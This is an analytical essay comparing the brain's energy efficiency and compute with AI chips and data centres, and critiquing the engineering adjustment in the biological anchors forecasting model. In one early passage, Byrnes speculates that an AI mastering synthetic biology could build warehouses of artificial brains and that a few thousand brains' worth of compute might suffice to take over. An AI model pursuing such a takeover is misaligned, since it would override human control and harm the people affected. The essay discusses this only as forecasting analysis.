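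If efficiency keeps improving at 40% a year, as it has for leading AI chips, going from the 5×10¹¹ FLOP per joule of the data center imagined earlier to the central estimate of 5×10¹³ for the brain would take 14 years. Improving by another six orders of magnitude would then take 41 years, while improving by one would take seven. Most of the difference between Yudkowsky's scenario and Cannell's would therefore appear after the 2040s, too late to affect a forecast centered on the 2030s. Cannell does expect trouble sooner for conventional chips, which in 2022 he thought had only one or two orders of magnitude of improvement left.

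Byrnes pointed out in the discussion of the prize announcement that even if efficiency stopped improving, developers could still buy more chips and electricity. If a machine as capable as a person used a thousand times the brain's power, its electricity would still cost well below his local minimum wage, and the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of power for them. He thinks matching the brain's efficiency would be enough for enormous effects. For example, an AI that had mastered synthetic biology could fill warehouses with millions of artificial brains, each larger than a human one and better cooled. He suggests that a few thousand brains' worth of computing might be enough to take over, given how much the conquistadors did with one brain each.

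Cannell largely agreed, but noted that efficiency matters a great deal for robots. He also calculated that the world's entire power production, a little under 5 terawatts, could run about 250 million such machines at 20 kilowatts each. This limits how widely people could use AI once it exists, but has little bearing on when the first one is built.

If Cannell's model were right, it would greatly constrain estimates of the brain's compute. At 2 watts per 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain's 20 watts could support only 10¹⁶. This would rule out the upper part of Carlsmith's plausible range, which the Landauer limit does not exclude. Cannell also criticizes Carlsmith for ignoring the energy used by wiring. But Cannell's limit depends on 8-bit synapses and on the disputed wire model. A forecaster could use it as a mild reason to favor lower estimates of brain FLOP/s, but not as a cap.

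In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell also estimates that 30 years of human learning takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. He predicts that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) will take roughly as much compute as training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In effect, he uses Cotra's lifetime anchor without her upward correction and gives it far more weight than she did.

Frontier training runs, at around 10²⁶ FLOP, have since passed the top of that range. They have produced very capable models, but no change yet on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is an imperfect test, since Cannell was predicting AGI rather than its economic effects. He also warned that FLOP aren't all that matters, because a brain moves far more data to and from memory over 30 years than he thought any training run had when he was writing.

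Inferring a training requirement from the brain's efficient hardware also requires assuming that the brain learns about as efficiently as anything could. Cannell believes this, partly because artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex, and partly because he correctly expected larger networks to keep improving. In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, he calls this side of his case "softer and less quantitative." Brains and machines might have arrived at similar solutions while both missing a better one.

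Yudkowsky makes a similar leap in the opposite direction when he treats wasteful ion pumps as a sign of wasteful algorithms. The brain could use a million times more energy than necessary on each operation and still run the best possible algorithm. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on energy. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can perform only about 100 sequential steps during a quick act of perception. A computer can perform a billion a second, and some problems take far fewer operations when the steps can build on each other. Cannell objects that a fast processor uses much of its time and energy fetching data from a large memory. Yudkowsky's speed argument, unlike his argument about ion pumps, concerns the number of operations, which is what the compute requirement measures, but it provides no estimate of how many a faster machine would save.

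## Comparing chips with the brain, per operation and per task

A chip's rated FLOP per joule is the FLOP/s on its data sheet divided by its power rating in watts. The central estimate for the brain, 5×10¹³ FLOP per joule, was about 120 times the rated figure for NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2017 and about 5 times in 2026. Chips in working data centers get far fewer FLOP per joule than their rated figures. Even so, AI already does some tasks with less energy than a brain uses, because the energy a task takes also depends on the number of operations.

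### Reading a data sheet

The V100 was NVIDIA's leading AI chip from its launch in 2017 until 2020, the year of Cotra's forecast. NVIDIA (2019) rates it at 125 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts, or 4.2×10¹¹ FLOP per joule. This rating is for 16-bit numbers, the lowest precision that the V100's specialized AI circuits can handle.

Newer chips also do arithmetic on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Multiplying shorter numbers takes fewer transistors and moves fewer bits, so halving the precision usually at least doubles the FLOP per joule. Since Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for the brain's work, the 8-bit rating is the natural one to compare with his estimate.

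Some chip ratings include operations that the chip skips. NVIDIA lists the H100, from 2022, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s on up to 700 watts, or 5.7×10¹² FLOP per joule. This sparse rating applies only to networks whose developers have set half the parameters to zero in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip those multiplications and, as NVIDIA explains, doubles its speed. The dense rating, for ordinary networks, is half as high, at 2.8×10¹² FLOP per joule. It is the fairer one to use here because Carlsmith also leaves out silent synapses, counting FLOP at a synapse only when a spike arrives.

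Sparse and dense ratings are easy to mix up. NVIDIA advertises its 2026 chip, Rubin, at 5×10¹⁶ 4-bit FLOP/s for running models, which is a sparse figure, and 3.5×10¹⁶ for training them, which is a dense one. One chart in NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet compares Rubin's sparse performance with the older B200's dense performance.

Google's chips raise a similar problem with precision. According to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips performs 42.5 exaflops (4.25×10¹⁹ FLOP/s) on 10 megawatts. That is 4.3×10¹² FLOP per joule for the whole pod, at 8-bit precision. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, announces that a pod of the 2026 training chip, TPU 8t, reaches 121 exaflops, nearly three times as much. But that figure is for 4-bit precision, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training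 and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so much of the increase may come from using shorter numbers. Google hasn't given the new chip's wattage, but Vahdat promises up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt, which would bring TPU 8t to about 8.5×10¹² FLOP per joule.

### From the chip to the data center

A data center draws much more power than its chips' ratings suggest. Epoch AI estimates that at peak operation a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply this by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4, so the whole site draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs. These factors come mostly from one generation of NVIDIA systems, and other estimates differ. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* puts that chip's all-in draw at about 1,700 watts, or about 1.7 times its 1,000-watt rating.

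NVIDIA's plans for a whole site imply higher energy efficiency than Epoch AI's factors do. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into 100 megawatts, with a combined 8-bit peak of 7×10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 7×10¹² FLOP per joule. That leaves 2,500 watts per GPU for everything, including cooling. By Epoch AI's factors, a Rubin chip running at 1,800 watts, the power NVIDIA assumes in its data sheet, would need about 4,400 watts. The site probably can't run all its chips at peak rate at once, in which case 7×10¹² is too high.

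Rubin's power rating is also uncertain. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays an unofficial report that NVIDIA raised it from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. If the chip's speed stayed the same, this increase would cut its FLOP per joule by about a fifth.

Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta reported getting 38 to 43% of its H100s' peak 16-bit rate when training its largest Llama 3 model. At 40% utilization, and with Epoch AI's factor of 2.44 for power, a data center gets about a sixth of the FLOP per joule on the chip's data sheet. This estimate slightly overstates the loss because a waiting chip draws less than full power.

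The table applies the same correction to every NVIDIA chip. Google's pod figures already include servers and networking, so the last column corrects them only for cooling and utilization.

| Hardware | 16-bit FLOP per joule | 8-bit | 4-bit | Gap, as rated | Gap, in a data center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 (2017) | 4.2×10¹¹ | none | none | 120 | 730 |
| H100 (2022) | 1.4×10¹² | 2.8×10¹² | none | 18 | 110 |
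| B200 (2024) | 2.3×10¹² | 4.5×10¹² | 9×10¹² | 11 | 68 |
| Rubin (2026), at 1,800 watts | 2.2×10¹² | 9.7×10¹² | 1.9×10¹³ | 5 | 31 |
| Ironwood pod (2025) | not given | 4.3×10¹² | none | 12 | 41 |
| TPU 8t pod (2026) | not given | up to 8.5×10¹², at mixed precision | not given | 6 | 21 |
| Brain, central estimate | | 5×10¹³ | | 1 | 1 |
| Brain, plausible range | | 5×10¹¹ to 5×10¹⁵ | | | |

All NVIDIA ratings in the table are dense, and the gaps use 8-bit arithmetic except for the V100. The 5×10¹¹ FLOP per joule assumed for the data center imagined earlier is about right for one full of H100s. A data center full of Rubin chips would get about 1.6×10¹². That is three times the brain's efficiency if the brain is at the bottom of its plausible range, but about 3,000 times less if the brain is at the top.

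The comparison also favors the brain if it includes the data center's cooling but not the brain's. A brain depends on a heart, lungs and gut to supply its fuel and carry away its heat. Dividing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the whole body's power, roughly 100 watts, gives 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which reduces the brain's advantage over Rubin in a data center from a factor of 31 to about 6.

Chatbots seem to get far fewer FLOP from each joule than training runs do. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply from a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours and 10¹⁴ FLOP, which implies only 5×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, although the energy figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. A model writes its reply one word fragment at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each one, so its arithmetic circuits are often idle. Better software can reduce this waste by letting many users share each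 fetch. NVIDIA reports in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that performance per watt on one model, DeepSeek V4, rose up to fivefold in a single month, an improvement that a forecast based only on chip ratings would have missed.

### When chips might match the brain

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the FLOP per joule of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, estimated that it doubled every three years, or grew about 26% a year.

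The precision a forecaster chooses makes just as much difference. At 16 bits, NVIDIA's leading chips improved by only about 20% a year between the V100 and Rubin. Rubin is no better than the B200 and barely ahead of Meta's MTIA, which Rahman listed at 2.1×10¹² in 2024. At 8 bits, NVIDIA's chips have improved by about 36% a year since the H100. A forecaster who always takes the lowest precision gets 53% a year from 2017 to 2026, but part of that gain comes from going from 16 bits to 4, and engineers can halve the number of bits only twice more.

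If chips' energy efficiency grows 40% a year from Rubin's 8-bit rating, it would reach the central estimate for the brain in about 2031. If it grows at that rate from what Rubin delivers in a data center, it would get there in about 2036. If efficiency doubles only every three years, these dates become 2033 and 2041. The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s matters as much as the growth rate, since each factor of ten in that estimate moves the date by about seven years at 40% growth.

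Physics probably allows chips to get that far. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips. They based it on the minimum energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires, plus the energy lost to leakage. Their central estimate is 4.7×10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits, about 240 times Rubin's rating.

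An 8-bit operation might take two to four times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which would put the 8-bit ceiling at 1.2 to 2.4×10¹⁵. Even a data center that delivered only a sixth of that would reach four to eight times the central estimate for the brain, but it would fall well short of 5×10¹⁵, the top of the brain's range. If the brain is that efficient, conventional chips will probably never match it per operation, however long the trend continues.

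### Neuromorphic and analog chips

Like the brain, neuromorphic chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many compute only when a spike arrives. IBM's TrueNorth, which Merolla and colleagues described in 2014, performed about 4.6×10¹⁰ synaptic operations per joule. Meier's figures for the brain give 5×10¹³ transmissions per joule, about a thousand times as many.

Analog chips multiply by passing a current through a component whose conductance stores a parameter, much as a synapse does in Cannell's description. Ambrogio and colleagues (2023) measured up to 1.24×10¹³ operations per joule on an IBM research chip that recognized speech. This is only slightly above Rubin's 8-bit rating, though Rubin is newer and made with a more advanced process. Analog designs may improve a great deal, but the measurements so far don't justify forecasting that brain-like hardware will suddenly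 close the gap.

### Energy per task

Estimates of the energy used for a typical chatbot reply are fairly consistent. In August 2025, Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for a text request to its Gemini app, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 for ChatGPT (compared in Mytton, *Energy use of AI inference*). Epoch AI had estimated about 0.3 in February 2025, and Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume*, finds that published numbers seem to converge near that figure.

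Mytton warns that the companies' figures cover different workloads and count different uses of energy. Google's figure, for example, includes idle machines and cooling. Google estimates that counting only the active AI chips would have lowered it to 0.10 watt-hours. Ostrovsky's 0.6 is higher partly because it includes some of the energy used to develop the model.

Longer requests use much more energy. According to *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, Epoch AI estimates 2.5 watt-hours for a request with 7,500 words of input and 40 watt-hours for one with 75,000. The same article cites the International Energy Agency's 2026 estimates for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, of about 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request and about 50 for one with reasoning. These two figures cover only the GPUs' electricity. Multiplied by Epoch AI's factor of 2.44, the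 figure for the request with reasoning would be about 120 watt-hours for the data center.

Willison describes a programmer's estimate from January 2026 that a day of heavy use of the coding agent Claude Code took about as much energy as running a dishwasher once, or a little over a kilowatt-hour. A brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour working day.

### Where to draw the boundary around a person

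Suppose a programming task takes a person two hours. An agent can also attempt it, and each attempt takes one reasoning request, uses 120 watt-hours, and succeeds half the time, so the agent needs two attempts on average. A person spends 15 minutes checking each attempt. The total is then 240 watt-hours for the agent plus the energy for half an hour of human checking.

| What counts as the person's energy | Watts | Person works alone | Agent works, person checks |
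| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain | 20 | 40 watt-hours | 250 watt-hours |
| Whole body | 100 | 200 watt-hours | 290 watt-hours |
| Body and workplace | 600 | 1,200 watt-hours | 540 watt-hours |

The workplace figure assumes 500 watts for a computer and a share of the office's lighting, heating and cooling. It could be much lower for somebody working at home on a laptop. The agent uses about six times as much energy as the person if only the brain is counted, but less than half as much if the workplace is included. If the agent succeeded every time, it would use 145 watt-hours, which is less than the 200 used by the person's whole body but still more than the brain uses.

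Published studies disagree for the same reason. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (Tomlinson et al., 2024) found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide than a person for each page of text. It drew the boundary around the writer's whole life, assigning each hour of writing its share of an average resident's annual emissions. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau et al., 2026) concludes that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI. It considers the brain itself and the energy needed to learn and adapt over a lifetime.

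Neither boundary measures how much energy giving a task to AI would save. A writer who hands a page to a chatbot still eats and heats a home, so most of the emissions in Tomlinson and colleagues' comparison would continue, as would the brain's 20 watts. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that concentrating adds only about one watt, so two hours of hard thinking adds about two watt-hours, plus whatever the writer's computer uses. The saving is larger if the person would otherwise have commuted or the employer would have needed a bigger office.

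Which energy use a forecaster should count depends on the question. The energy used by a person's body and workplace is relevant to whether AI can do a job more cheaply than that person, although wages matter far more than electricity to that comparison. A comparison of the brain's computing with a machine's should count only the brain's energy.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

An AI system can use more energy than the brain per operation and still use less on a whole task, because the energy a task takes is its total FLOP divided by FLOP per joule. If the system gets a given factor fewer FLOP per joule than the brain, it uses less energy on the task whenever it needs fewer FLOP by more than that factor.

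A person who writes 300 words an hour takes 50 minutes to write a 250-word page, and their brain uses about 17 watt-hours in that time. A chatbot that produces the page with 0.3 watt-hours uses about 56 times less energy. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs 3×10¹⁸ FLOP while the person writes the page, 30,000 times as many as the 10¹⁴ in the chatbot's reply. The chatbot gets about 540 times fewer FLOP from each joule, so its energy advantage on the page is 30,000 divided by 540, or about 56.

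The same arithmetic can favor the brain. At the chatbot's FLOP per joule, the agent's 120 watt-hours would be enough for about 4×10¹⁶ FLOP. The brain performs 7×10¹⁸ in two hours, about 180 times as many. But it also performs 540 times as many FLOP per joule, so a single attempt by the agent takes three times as much energy as the brain uses.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, formalizes this distinction. In the model, the least power needed for a given amount of intelligence is proportional to F/α, where F is the energy the hardware wastes relative to the Landauer limit and α is how much intelligence each irreversible operation yields. Better chips lower F, and better algorithms raise α. Perrier assumes that intelligence can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible operations, and doesn't measure F or α for a brain or an AI system. The model is therefore more useful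 for distinguishing hardware from algorithms than for predicting either.

Forecasters can compare the energy used per task without knowing the brain's FLOP/s, the most uncertain number in the field, because it cancels out. If the true figure were 10¹³, the brain would perform only 300 times as many operations as the chatbot and its advantage per joule would shrink to 5.4, but it would still use 56 times as much energy. The ratio does depend on whether the two pages are equally good, and on counting everything the brain did for 50 minutes, including seeing and sitting upright, as part of writing.

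It also covers only work that AI can already do. We can know that a chatbot needs 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a page without knowing how many FLOP/s a model would need to run a research laboratory, or how much computation training that model would take.

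## The adjustment for human engineering in the biological anchors model

Cotra's engineering adjustment multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by ten, based partly on comparisons of how much energy machines and organs use to do the same job.

The model needs an adjustment of this kind because AI designs improve over time, while the brain's FLOP/s stays the same. A forecaster who assumed that an AI would need exactly as many FLOP/s as a brain would have reached the same figure in 1980 as in 2020, despite 40 years of algorithmic progress. The adjustment represents how good algorithms were in 2020, and the model's estimate of later algorithmic progress starts from there.

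### Comparing machines with organs

The energy comparisons come from an informal document of about eight pages by Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers. Christiano looked for problems that both engineers and evolution had worked on, and compared how much energy or mass each solution needed for a given level of performance. He concluded that human artifacts are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than biological ones, and that the gap in manufacturing costs is another two to four orders of magnitude wider.

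| Artifact | Biological counterpart | Measure | Artifact's performance, in orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 1–2 worse |
| Solar panel | Plant | Share of sunlight converted | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Plant | Payback period | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver | Payback period | 2 worse |
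| V100 chip | Brain | FLOP per joule | 1–2 worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse |
| Photodetector | Eye | Overall performance for a given power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Animal movement | Energy use | 2 worse |

The payback period is how long a device has to run before it has captured or stored as much energy as it took to make.

These are rough estimates. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages around 170 watts. Christiano didn't know how much power a kidney uses, so he took its share of body mass, about 0.5%, and assumed it uses the same share of the body's 80 watts, or roughly half a watt. By this estimate, the machine uses about 340 times as much power as the kidney. But organs don't use energy in proportion to their mass. The same method would give the brain less than 2 watts, when it actually uses 20. Kidneys also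 use an unusually large amount of energy for their weight, so the real gap is probably smaller.

Christiano estimated the energy needed to make a solar panel from its price. Panels cost about a dollar per watt of capacity, and a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours at five cents each. One watt of capacity would need 20,000 hours of full sunlight to generate that much, or about 4,000 days at five hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so they recover the energy used to build them about 8,000 times faster. This method counts the whole price of a panel, including wages and profits, as energy. Christiano thought it could overstate evolution's advantage by up to an order of magnitude.

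Christiano's manufacturing estimates are even less certain. One of them implied that a leaf takes about a minute to recover the energy used to make it, which is hundreds of times faster than any plant grows. He noted the discrepancy and said he had little confidence in these numbers.

The result of the comparison with the eye depends heavily on how a forecaster combines several measures. The most balanced image sensor Christiano found, from 2003, used about ten times as much power as an eye, with a tenth of the resolution in time and a hundredth of the precision. Multiplying these differences makes the sensor about four orders of magnitude worse. He reduced this to between three and four, partly because researchers measure the eye's sharpness at the center of the visual field, and most of the field is much blurrier.

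Some rows in the table don't match the calculations behind them. Christiano calculated that equipment for turning electricity into liquefied gas takes about 20,000 hours to recover the energy used to make it, while a liver storing fat takes about 12 hours. The gap is three orders of magnitude, but the table lists two. For manufacturing a V100, he calculated a gap of five orders of magnitude, but the table lists four. For locomotion he had only a few notes, such as a comparison of a 20 kg robot arm that lifts 5 kg with a 4 kg human arm that lifts 20 kg. Those figures measure strength relative to weight, so they don't support the table's entry for energy use.

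Christiano found the gaps "surprisingly consistent," but they range from one order of magnitude better to four worse. The six rows that measure performance in operation average about 1.75 orders of magnitude worse, a little below his typical range of two to three. Including the rows for payback and manufacturing raises the average to about 2.3.

The sample also leaves out organs that have no practical artificial replacement yet, such as the liver. Christiano pointed out that a prosthetic organ a hundred times less efficient than the original would often be useless, so companies have little reason to build one. Including such organs would probably widen the average gap. On the other hand, the sample also leaves out machines that do things no animal can, such as jet aircraft.

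### The brain and the V100

The most relevant row compares a brain with a chip. Christiano assumed that a V100 delivers 50 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts, about 40% of its rated speed, and that a brain delivers 1,000 trillion on 20 watts:

(10¹⁵ ÷ 20) ÷ (5×10¹³ ÷ 300) = 300

The brain therefore gets about 300 times as many FLOP from each joule, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more. Christiano thought this overstated the difference by about a factor of ten, for three reasons. The V100 moves more data for each FLOP than simulating something like a brain would require, and he expected that engineers could reduce this almost tenfold. The V100 also uses 16-bit numbers where 8 bits would probably do, which he counted as a factor of four. And 1,000 trillion FLOP/s was at the top of his range for the brain, which started at 100 trillion.

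Applying all three corrections in full, with the middle of Christiano's range for the brain, would lower the ratio by a factor of about 100 and leave the brain only about three times better. Christiano instead settled on a gap of about a factor of 30 (1.5 orders of magnitude). He attributed the tenfold difference between these estimates to chips organizing their computation in a way that is easier to program. So even in the row closest to AI, judgment changes the result by about a factor of ten.

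### How two or three orders of magnitude became one

Cotra told Filan that she got from these comparisons to a factor of ten by making two adjustments. Human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, but a transformative model wouldn't have to do everything a brain does, which she thought might reduce the compute needed by one order of magnitude. The net increase of one order of magnitude puts her median model at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A forecaster who agrees with Cotra about engineering but thinks transformative AI has to match everything a brain does should drop the second adjustment and use a factor of about a hundred.

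In 2026, David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, gave a different number, commenting that Cotra had estimated 2020 algorithms to be "~2.5 OOM worse" than the brain, give or take one order of magnitude (OOM). This seems to be the engineering penalty before the discount, since 2.5 is the middle of Christiano's typical range. But subtracting one from 2.5 leaves 1.5, a factor of about 32, so the two accounts only roughly agree. The difference of half an order of magnitude probably reflects Cotra's judgment about other evidence, since she chose the final factor by intuition rather than by adding up the parts.

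Some of that other evidence pointed to a smaller penalty. Cotra compared AI models with animals whose brains perform about as much computation. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. Taken at face value, this means AI designs were already about as good as evolution's. But there is no agreed way to compare skill at StarCraft with skill at finding flowers and navigating back to a hive.

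### How the adjustment affects training compute

The adjustment has a large effect because it raises both F, the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P, its number of parameters, in Cotra's training formula. Cotra assumes that P grows in proportion to F because each parameter in a typical network is used in 1 to 100 FLOP per input. A model might have to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second to keep up with a person. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, so a model running on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

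If the adjustment multiplies F by a, it also multiplies P by a, and the training requirement rises by a factor of

a × a^α = a^(1+α)

Cotra's median for α is 0.8. Many theoretical results suggest a value of 1, while experiments on language models gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure. The table shows how much each adjustment changes the training requirement compared with a model that runs on the same number of FLOP/s as the brain.

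| Assumption | Model's FLOP/s relative to the brain | Change in training compute, α = 0.8 | Change in training compute, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designs as good as evolution's, with the discount for an easier job | 0.1 | 63 times less | 100 times less |
| No net adjustment | 1 | none | none |
| Cotra's median | 10 | 63 times more | 100 times more |
| A penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude, with the discount | 32 | 500 times more | 1,000 times more |
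| A penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude, without the discount | 320 | 32,000 times more | 100,000 times more |

The half-order-of-magnitude difference between Schneider-Joseph's figure and Cotra's therefore changes the compute requirement about eightfold. Between the first and last rows, the requirement changes by a factor of about two million at α = 0.8. In the first row, the median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor would fall from 10³¹ FLOP to about 2.5×10²⁷, only 25 times the compute used in recent frontier training runs.

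Cotra's factor of 63 amounts to about 16 years of algorithmic progress at the 30% a year she expected, or about four years at the threefold annual rate researchers have since measured.

This leverage depends on inefficient designs needing more parameters as well as more FLOP, but they might need only more FLOP. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, did a great deal of computation with relatively few learned parameters. If bad engineering wasted FLOP but added no parameters, a tenfold adjustment would raise the training requirement tenfold instead of 63-fold. Cotra's genome anchor works this way because it fixes the number of parameters. She also expects researchers to look for designs with fewer parameters for the same amount of computation, since these need less training data.

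The adjustment affects the overall forecast less than it affects any one neural network anchor, because the evolution anchor doesn't use the adjustment and the lifetime anchor has its own upward correction.

### Whether kidneys are evidence about algorithms

Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning algorithms in 2020. Dialysis machines and solar panels would have given a very similar estimate 20 years earlier or 20 years later. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reprinted the comment in *Open Thread 422* (2026) and asked whether everyone had missed this.

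Christiano's notes on the history of each technology allow a rough test. In 2000, a Celeron processor performed 500 million FLOP/s on 20 watts. By his figures, the V100 is about 6,700 times more efficient, although he judged the real improvement to be closer to a thousandfold. If it was a thousandfold, the chip in 2000 was between four and five orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the brain, compared with between one and two for the V100.

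But this came from engineers making better chips, which the biological anchors model already includes in the price of compute. Using chip efficiency in the engineering adjustment as well counts it twice. The effect on Cotra's number is small, because the average of the rows is nearly the same without the chip.

If the chip were the only one of the six operating comparisons to have changed since 2000, the average gap in 2000 would have been half an order of magnitude wider, enough to raise the training requirement about eightfold. Even at Cotra's slow rate, algorithmic progress would have lowered the requirement by a factor of about 190 over the same 20 years. At the measured rate of threefold a year, the factor would have been more than three billion. Nobody knows whether either rate applies that far back, but Schneider-Joseph seems to be right that the comparisons would have left out most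 of the change.

The comparisons would be more useful if there were a reason to expect roughly the same gap between human and natural designs in every field. One commenter on the model, who had called this idea crazy, later said that to be credible it would need a clear rule for choosing what to measure, more examples, evidence that the gap was also similar across fields in 1950 or 2000, and a theory of why this happens. For instance, if evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, the gap between them might depend mainly on how much searching each has done, whatever the problem.

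Christiano's notes suggest that the gaps have not stayed similar. He estimated that chips become about ten times more efficient every five years. Solar panels have become about a hundred times cheaper since the 1960s, and dialysis was already fairly economical then. If fields improve at such different rates, their gaps with biology can't stay equal for long, so any agreement around the time of Cotra's forecast was partly a coincidence.

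Energy use is also a questionable measure. An animal has to find food for every joule it uses, so evolution has strongly favored saving energy. Chip designers have had less reason to save it because, as Christiano noted, electricity is a very small part of the total cost of using a GPU. A gap in energy use may therefore reflect different priorities more than different levels of skill. AI developers do have a strong reason to save FLOP, because FLOP determine how many expensive chips they need.

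Flight raises the same problem. AI Impacts compared the energy efficiency of nine flying machines with that of albatrosses and monarch butterflies, and found that the animals were the most efficient. It measured both distance traveled per unit of energy and distance multiplied by mass per unit of energy. The choice of measure matters because a butterfly weighs about half a gram and a loaded jumbo jet can weigh hundreds of tons. The jet uses vastly more energy per kilometer than the butterfly, but it moves hundreds of millions of times as much mass.

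Christiano's notes compare flyers by size instead. The smallest drone he found was 40 millimeters across, while the smallest flying insect is about 0.15 millimeters, nearly 300 times smaller. None of these ratios would have helped anyone in 1900 predict when airplanes would carry passengers across an ocean. Airplanes changed travel without matching an albatross's energy efficiency, because passengers wanted speed and airlines could buy fuel.

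### Using the adjustment as a weak prior

The best defense of Cotra's adjustment is that in 2020 she had little better evidence. Leaving it out would also have meant making an assumption, that AI designs were exactly as good as the brain's. The general argument for a penalty was reasonable too. When Filan asked how nature could do better than intelligent engineers, Cotra replied that people had "so, so much less time." A tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a hundred years, while evolution had billions of years to work on eyes and other organs. Engineers can plan ahead and copy what evolution has found, but it isn't obvious that this makes up for the difference.

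Cotra was uncertain about the factor of ten, so she added about two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation of her estimate of F. Because the training formula raises F to the power 1.8, an error of two orders of magnitude in F becomes an error of 3.6 orders of magnitude in the training requirement. Used this way, the comparisons with organs are only weak evidence that a moderate penalty is more likely than none or a gigantic one.

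Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the whole method on similar grounds. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but still finds the method useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. The adjustment is better suited to setting those limits than to estimating a median date, which can move by years if the factor changes from 10 to 30.

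Cotra also checked her estimate for very large errors. She argued that if the training requirement were about ten orders of magnitude lower than she estimated, the models of 2020 should have been as capable as primates or large birds, which they clearly weren't. This check assumes that her formula for scaling from small models to large ones is about right. It is too coarse to distinguish between adjustments of 1, 10 and 100, which change the training requirement by less than four orders of magnitude.

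Forecasters should rely less on a weak prior as direct evidence arrives, and they now have much more of that evidence. Ostrovsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP for a chatbot's reply gives a rough value of F. If the reply is a 250-word page, each word takes 4×10¹¹ FLOP. Cotra puts conversational English at about 2.5 words a second, so a chatbot at that pace would use about 10¹² FLOP per subjective second. That is a thousandth of the central estimate for the brain and a ten-thousandth of Cotra's median for a transformative model.

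The programming agent discussed earlier gives a similar result. Its two attempts, at about 4×10¹⁶ FLOP each, come to about 10¹³ FLOP for each second of the two hours a person would need.

These systems have not transformed the world economy, so their values of F don't show how many FLOP/s a transformative model will need. They also come from tasks that AI is good at. But they are measurements of AI algorithms, which the adjustment is supposed to describe. A forecaster revising Cotra's model today could start with the FLOP/s of current systems and estimate how much more computation would fix their remaining failures. F could then easily be below 10¹⁵, which would make the net adjustment less than one.

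## Comparing the energy spent on learning: a childhood, evolution and a training run

Whether AI seems to learn less efficiently than people depends on what a forecaster counts as the brain's training. A human brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of times as much energy, so AI looks far less efficient if only those years count. But evolution also helped to make the brain, and by the usual estimates it involved vastly more computation than any training run so far, so including it can make AI look efficient.

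### A childhood and a training run

Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so a brain running on 20 watts would use about 3.5 megawatt-hours in that time. The brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use, according to Quanta Magazine, so the whole body would use about 17.5 megawatt-hours. This estimate is slightly too high because small children eat less than adults.

The best-documented recent training run is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100 chip-hours, with each chip rated at 700 watts. Including other computing equipment multiplies the power by 2.03, and including cooling and electrical losses multiplies it by another 1.2. Average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak. The total is therefore about 310 gigawatt-hours, or 88,000 times what a brain uses in 20 years. The chip-hour estimate is uncertain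 because it relies on vague public statements by xAI.

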